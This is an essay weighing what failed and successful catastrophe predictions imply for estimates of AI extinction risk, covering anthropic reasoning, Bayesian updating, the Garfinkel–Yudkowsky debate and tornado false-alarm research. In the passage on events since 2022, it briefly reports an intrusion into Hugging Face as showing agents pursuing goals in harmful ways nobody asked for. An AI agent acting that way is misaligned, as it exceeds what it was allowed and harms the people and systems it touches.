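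Alexander also explains why it matters how someone found an example. Suppose a hundred factors decide a war, and a supporter of Russia reports that Russia has good tanks. If the supporter went looking for favourable facts, the report shows only that Russia leads on at least one factor, which listeners could have guessed. The same fact would be slightly informative if the supporter had picked a factor at random. The coffee example is like the first case.

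His standard needs some adjustment, though. Doctors were warning about tobacco long before most smokers listened, so tobacco is a warning that came true as well as a danger that people ignored. A danger that nobody warned about shows that the absence of warnings doesn't guarantee safety, but it isn't evidence of how often warnings are right. To learn how informative a warning is, a researcher would have to compare how often disaster follows a warning with how often it strikes without one. That takes four counts, including the many years in which nobody warned of anything and nothing happened.

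Alexander admits that people on his own side use the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had found this a useful caution against calling superintelligence impossible, then realised it was also a single example.

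By contrast, the blogger algon33 argues in "The Doomers Were Right" (2025) that many of the mocked warnings were correct. Coffee houses did breed revolution, as kings had feared. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing did make people value memorising less, as Socrates had feared. algon33 concedes that the warners exaggerated the harm and missed larger benefits, but adds that people in the past might not agree that the exchange was worth it, since they valued some of what was lost.

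Readers objected that these examples were as selective as the ones on the other side, and asked for unbiased data. Some also pointed out that predicting a decline in memorising is very different from predicting mass death. Both objections seem right. Most of the old fears had no deadline, so they would not qualify for a tally. But the essay is a useful reminder that a mocked warning may have been partly true, as were five of the 29 predictions in the tally, including the British planners' forecast of bombing.

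### Reassurances that failed

Prominent people have also reassured the public shortly before a disaster. In October 1929 Irving Fisher of Yale, one of the best-known economists in America, said that share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau and that he expected them to be a good deal higher within a few months. By mid-November, the Dow Jones index had lost nearly half its September value, and it kept falling until 1932. Roger Babson, a financial adviser, had warned of a crash that September, but he had given much the same warning in each of the two previous years.

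On 30 September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, returned from Munich, where he had agreed to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. He told a crowd he believed it was "peace for our time". German troops occupied Prague the following March, and Britain was at war within a year.

Fisher and Chamberlain are famous because their reassurances failed so badly. Their two examples therefore can't show that reassurances are usually wrong, just as Ehrlich's failed predictions can't show that warnings usually are. Disasters are rare, so most people who say that nothing terrible will happen this year are right, but people rarely quote them afterwards.

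Sceptics who disputed particular warnings have a better record than the warners, but still a mixed one. Mysak was much closer than Whitney on municipal defaults, and the US Commerce Department was right that the year 2000 bug would hardly affect growth. The French and German officials who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine were wrong. However, sceptics usually get into the record by disagreeing with a famous warning, so if the sample contains too many failed warnings, it also contains too many successful sceptics.

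### Disasters that somebody predicted

Unlike the lists of failures, the 2017 book *Warnings* collects warnings that came true. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, wrote it with R. P. Eddy, who had also worked on the National Security Council. They call their forecasters Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whom the gods cursed to see the future and never be believed. A 2017 Shelf Awareness review describes the book's seven case studies as "accurate visions of looming disasters".

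Ivor van Heerden, the deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane centre, modelled how a storm would push the sea into New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina, which flooded the city in 2005. Other cases include a seismologist who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant and an accountant who warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

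Clarke writes in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that he began by noticing how often investigators find, after a disaster, an expert who saw it coming. But so many people issue warnings that an investigator who looks back from a disaster will usually find someone who predicted it. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of the article, replied that he could set up a blog for every major city in the world and predict an economic slump on each. He would be right about a few cities and would deserve no credit. Van Heerden's case is stronger because he had modelled the particular danger, but this method of selection would also have found lucky guessers.

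Clarke and Eddy know that many warnings are baseless, and they offer a way to tell these from sound ones. Their "Cassandra coefficient" has 24 factors covering the warning, the decision-makers, the forecaster and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists several, such as whether the event has never happened before, whether nobody in government is clearly responsible for it, and whether the forecaster has an off-putting personality. Analysts weigh the factors by judgment instead of using a formula.

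Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applies the coefficient to the Madoff case, one of the book's successes. The forecaster scored high and the decision-makers moderate, but the warning and the critics scored low, so the reviewer would have given the case fairly low priority. The reviewer, who picks shares for a living, ignores most warnings about companies because the correct ones are too hard to tell from the mistaken ones. The book pays little attention to failed warnings, such as those about the year 2000 bug.

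Many of the 24 factors describe why people ignore a warning, and people ignore false warnings for the same reasons. Peter Wadhams would have done well on several of the factors about the forecaster. He was a proven expert, relied on decades of data and felt responsible for telling the public, but he was wrong about the Arctic. To test the coefficient, someone would have to apply it to a mix of true and false warnings without knowing which were which.

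The second half of *Warnings* is better evidence than the first, because Clarke and Eddy wrote it before they could know the outcomes. They picked seven future dangers: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, AI, internet-connected devices and genetic modification. A pandemic arrived within three years, but it was the easiest of the seven to foresee, and reviewers mention no deadline.

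### Why nobody can record a correct extinction prediction

Rode and Fischbeck, writing about forecasts of apocalypse, noted that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Anyone looking back will therefore find that every extinction prediction whose date has passed was wrong, however dangerous the past was.

Some researchers think this misleads people about the risk itself. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that estimates based on past frequencies are therefore too low for catastrophes that could wipe out the observers. The shadow is the set of histories that nobody could have lived to see. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, applied the idea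 to old predictions of doom.

Their argument uses a simple model. In each period there is a chance *P* of a giant volcanic eruption, and humanity has a chance *Q* of surviving an eruption if one comes. Among the worlds where people are still alive at the end of a period, the share that had an eruption is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 1 in 11, so survivors would tend to find signs of an eruption in only about 9% of past periods, although the real chance each time was 50%. It looks as though they should multiply the rate they see by 5.5.

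*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts the formula but rejects that conclusion, because it overlooks the evidence that survival provides. If eruptions had a 50% chance per period, humanity would survive twenty periods only about six times in a million. If the chance were 1 in 11, it would survive them 18% of the time. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower figure, and this evidence exactly cancels the correction. *Against anthropic shadow*, another forum post, also concludes that the two effects cancel.

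Thomas makes the point with a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She and an Earthling both find a living planet with the same number of old eruptions. Since they have the same evidence about volcanoes, they should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have found a dead planet.

This seems right, although it depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason when the number of observers is a matter of chance. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival does count against people who predicted extinction, heavily if they were sure of it and only slightly if they gave it a small chance.

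Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow has little effect on estimates for disasters that leave most people alive. When everyone is certain to survive, *Q* is 1 and the formula gives *P*. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, so a European had roughly a 93% chance of living through it. If the chance of such a war was 50%, survivors would find one in 48% of comparable periods.

None of the 18 failed predictions in the tally needed everyone to die in order to come true. Even Russell's allowed for survivors.

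## How much should a prominent person's warning change an estimate of AI risk?

A listener can judge a new warning by working out how often similar warnings have come true and applying that rate to it. Alternatively, the listener can start with a separate estimate of the danger and use the record of old predictions to decide how far the warning should change it. The first method's result depends heavily on which predictions the listener counts, even though it looks more objective.

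### What a run of failures implies

Rode and Fischbeck's 48 expired climate predictions are the longest run of failures in the record. Even so, 48 failures don't prove that the next prediction will fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance that it comes true. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

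(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule starts by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in 48 trials, the estimate is 1 in 50, or 2%.

When there are no real successes, the estimate depends entirely on the imaginary success added to the count. Some statisticians prefer to add half a success and half a failure, which would give 1% instead. Calculating an upper limit avoids having to choose how much to add. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 6% for 48 failures.

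Both calculations treat the 48 predictions as independent, but some speakers set a new date whenever the old one passed, and many shared the same fears. If *n* results have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. A correlation of only 0.08 would make the 48 predictions equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Laplace's rule then gives 8%, and the upper limit rises to 26%.

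The choice of reference class, meaning the past cases the new one is compared with, matters even more. For records with some successes, the limit in the table is the success rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many successes or fewer.

| Predictions counted | Successes | Chance for the next one | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired climate predictions | 0 of 48 | 2% | 6% |
| The same, if worth only 10 independent cases | 0 of 10 | 8% | 26% |
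| All 29 labelled catastrophe predictions | 2 of 29 | 10% | 20% |
| The same, plus the three that made their authors famous | 5 of 32 | 18% | 30% |
| All 29, counting "partly true" and "late" as successes | 8 of 29 | 29% | 44% |
| AI warnings, leaving out the disputed ones | 0 of 2 | 25% | 78% |

No formula can show which row a new warning belongs in. Someone who wants to dismiss the warning can choose the first row, although that list could hardly have included a correct prediction. The last row is closest in subject, but its two cases are far too few to be useful.

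### Treating the warning as evidence

The success rate of past warnings can't show on its own whether a warning is informative, because a low rate can mean either that the people giving the warnings had poor judgment or that they were warning about very unlikely events. Suppose each disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening, and experts are ten times as likely to warn of it when it is coming than when it isn't. Only about 2% of their warnings will come true, but each one should still raise a listener's estimate about tenfold.

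A listener can update on a warning by multiplying the odds of a catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, so a ratio of 9 would raise them to 9 to 19, or about 32%.

| Chance the speaker warns if a catastrophe is coming | Chance the speaker warns if none is coming | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the warning, from 5% |
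|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |

A speaker's past false alarms are evidence about the second column, the chance that they would warn even if the danger weren't real. The more often someone has warned of disasters that weren't coming, the closer the ratio is to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the estimate at 5%. The estimate would fall below 5% only if the speaker were less likely to warn when the danger was real than when it wasn't, which is true of few people.

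A record of false alarms is a reason to ignore the speaker and rely on other evidence, such as tests of AI systems, incidents, and the arguments themselves. Such a record doesn't show that the risk is zero.

The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the speaker in the first row had looked into AI and given no warning, the listener's estimate should have dropped from 5% to about 0.6%. Anyone who would have found Geoffrey Hinton's silence reassuring should, to be consistent, raise their estimate of the risk after his warning.

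These ratios are guesses, because nobody has data on how often AI researchers would issue warnings in a world where AI was safe. Also, if a listener's starting estimate of 5% already reflects what Hinton thinks, hearing him repeat his view on the radio should not change that estimate.

### Many warnings from one source

Three people warn of the same catastrophe, and each warning alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 27, and an estimate of 5% should rise to 59%. If the second and third only repeat what they learned from the first, the combined ratio is still 3, and the estimate should rise to 14%.

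Most real cases fall between the two. How much each extra warning should count depends on how much more likely it was to be given if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, given the earlier warnings. Someone convinced by a persuasive book would probably give the warning whether or not the book was right.

The formula that reduced 48 climate predictions to 10 also applies here. If the errors in people's opinions have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred opinions is about as good as averaging two independent ones, and a thousand is hardly any better. A long list of signatures on an open letter shows that a concern is widespread, but it may provide little more evidence than the first few names. A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who used to disagree or who reached the conclusion through different reasoning.

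### The argument over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Few people have warned about AI for as long as Eliezer Yudkowsky, or with as much certainty. His 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" presented human extinction from AI as almost inevitable. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

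Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. But he thought many newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be, partly because they trusted Yudkowsky and didn't know about his earlier predictions.

The first of these dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and that this would lead to extinction unless someone created a superintelligent AI first. According to Garfinkel, this belief was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

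In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the institute's own AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." In the next sentence he called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding.

Both predictions failed. Yudkowsky was not widely known when he made them, so they don't belong in a tally of famous people's warnings. He was also mainly predicting when a technology would arrive. His claim that nanotechnology would wipe people out was never tested, because the technology didn't arrive.

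Garfinkel adds several examples that are open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team with little computing power would have a few deep insights and write an AI that could improve its own code and would soon be far more powerful than anything else in the world. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and AI developers have since needed enormous amounts of both. Hanson also erred in the debate by praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

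Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify the 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls assigning. Whether readers consider that estimate an error depends on whether they accept the criticisms of the case.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely give a better impression. He later said he had read many old papers and mailing lists and used the cases that came to mind first. He also conceded he had not done enough to support his overall claim about deference.

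That admission greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a search through decades of someone's writing would turn up two dramatic failures 95% of the time if the writer is overconfident, and 50% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so a reader who began with even odds should be about 66% sure that the writer is overconfident. Two such failures in a small random sample of Yudkowsky's forecasts would have been much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

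### The replies to Garfinkel

One critic compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel answered that people who write foolish school essays don't usually found an organisation and spend years acting on them. He also thought the old belief was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's newer one about AI, since both held that a new technology was about to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and has pointed out that almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts in 1999.

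The similarity makes the example worth keeping, but it deserves less weight because it is more than twenty years old, which is long enough for someone to learn to forecast better. Garfinkel looked for an explanation from Yudkowsky of what the nanotechnology mistake had taught him about predicting AI, and didn't find one. Yudkowsky has also called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and without a deadline nobody can check whether his forecasts have improved.

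The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He argued that people who break new ground make more big claims than people who wait for others to go first, and so more big mistakes, which makes a mixed track record unavoidable for them. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserved more trust on this than almost anyone.

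Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually accurate probabilities. He said that by 2022 the people in this debate already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, showed why that difference matters. Work to prevent an engineered pandemic from ending humanity is wasted if AI ends it anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is below 50%, the pandemic work loses less than half its value. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, its value falls by a factor of 10,000. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, which would mean a factor of 20. A donor would make very different choices depending on which of these numbers they copied.

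Garfinkel's list also leaves out Yudkowsky's successes. He was among the first to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous, and many researchers later agreed. One participant thought nobody was a better guide to the subject for about a decade from 2004. Garfinkel objected that being first doesn't make someone reliable about the details. The first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of Covid-19 seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to the idea, and may have been early only because they tend to believe things before there is enough evidence.

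Yudkowsky persuaded many of the people who now agree with him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never read him. One participant suggested looking at Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who had studied the problem for years and gave a similar chance of doom. Another replied that MIRI was unlikely to have chosen a director who disagreed.

Events since 2022 have supported Yudkowsky's case in some ways and weakened it in others. AI has improved faster than almost everyone expected, and AI systems now seem to be speeding up AI research, which is part of what he described in 2008. The intrusion into Hugging Face showed that agents can pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody asked for. But the progress has come from large companies with vast computing power, and outsiders could follow much of it on benchmarks. None of this tests his near-certainty of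 extinction, because someone who put the risk at 10% could have expected the same events.

In 2001 he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and he later decided that it would probably be fatal. His ambition gave him a strong reason to find AI safe, so his change of mind is better evidence than a warning from someone who had always disliked the technology. His certainty is much less informative, because he also sounded very sure about nanotechnology. A listener should take his arguments seriously but give little weight to his numerical estimate.

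### Are the probabilities good enough for governments?

Garfinkel and his critics all assumed that an accurate estimate would be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any current estimate. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so to those who disagree, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't a justification.

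They consider three ways to support a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal makes a related point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend based on deaths that AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

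The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. That works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a huge one should occur. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining option is expert judgment, but the experts disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two figures differ at least 100-fold.

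They argue that track records can't settle the disagreement, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises a forecaster for exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster is wrong only about events less likely than 1%, and by less than one percentage point. The Brier score squares that small error, so it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

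That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. A test made only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they still wouldn't know whether someone without that habit was right about AI.

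Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster is better off guessing high. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

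The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. The accusation is mostly unfair, since they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular numbers have too little basis.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a more practical answer in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argued that probabilities for unique events can still help policymakers, alongside scenarios and other tools. They also let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. The record supports this for benchmarks and revenue, but in the tournament, people's accuracy on early questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

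Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment that uncertainty "cuts both ways". He asked how they can be confident in their judgment of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk. He thought policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

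Englander's objection seems right, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgment about the risk, even if nobody writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

Most estimates also don't specify what people will do about the danger. If governments were certain to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. An estimate of AI risk can likewise be low because the forecaster expects people to prevent the catastrophe. To be useful for policy, a forecast should give the chance of catastrophe with and without a proposed measure.

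### Acting on a small probability

A precaution is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. The probability at which the two are equal is

cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

The disagreement between forecasters matters for some decisions and not others, as an example with invented figures shows. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a testing programme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A slowdown that costs $1 trillion and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2%. The tournament's median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and its median AI expert, at 3%, should therefore both support the testing programme, but only the expert should support the slowdown.

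A listener who isn't sure whom to believe can still support cheap precautions, since it mostly doesn't matter for that decision whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%. Justifying an expensive measure requires a more reliable estimate.

The formula stops being useful if people treat the loss as infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify any precaution, however burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. One answer is that a badly designed restriction might itself make a catastrophe more likely. The same loss then counts both for and against the restriction, so the probabilities matter again.

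### What false alarms cost

Weather forecasters have far more experience with false alarms than anyone who warns about AI. The US National Weather Service's official goal allows up to 71% of its tornado warnings to be false alarms, according to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*. Sheltering briefly is a minor inconvenience for a family, whereas a tornado that arrives without warning can kill them.

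Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. This seems to have happened after a series of deadly tornadoes in spring 2011. Bewley and colleagues report that forecasters issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes struck without a warning, and people had less time to protect themselves. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, but earlier research suggests that forecasters were trying to avoid false alarms.

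False alarms may also lead to deaths if people stop responding to warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They expected otherwise similar tornadoes to kill between 12% and 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, so the Weather Service couldn't save lives just by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

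That study didn't observe what people did when they heard the warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 804 people, taken within a month of severe weather in their area. When a county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had false-alarm ratios above 50%. Few of the people contacted agreed to take part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

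A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether residents took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

False alarms probably make some people less likely to respond, but the evidence doesn't support the common fear that the public soon stops listening. But about a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, so people regularly see that the warnings can be right. Warnings of extinction from AI can't keep the public's trust this way, because nobody would be alive to see one proved right.

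A false alarm about AI could also do far more harm than a short stay in a shelter, if governments respond by halting useful work. A warning that sounds too certain can do harm before anyone knows whether it is false. Garfinkel worried that extreme estimates without strong support lead some people to dismiss the whole subject, and Shah said several machine-learning researchers had told him about "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Someone who thinks the risk is 5% can avoid part of this harm by saying 5%, which is enough to justify the cheaper precautions.
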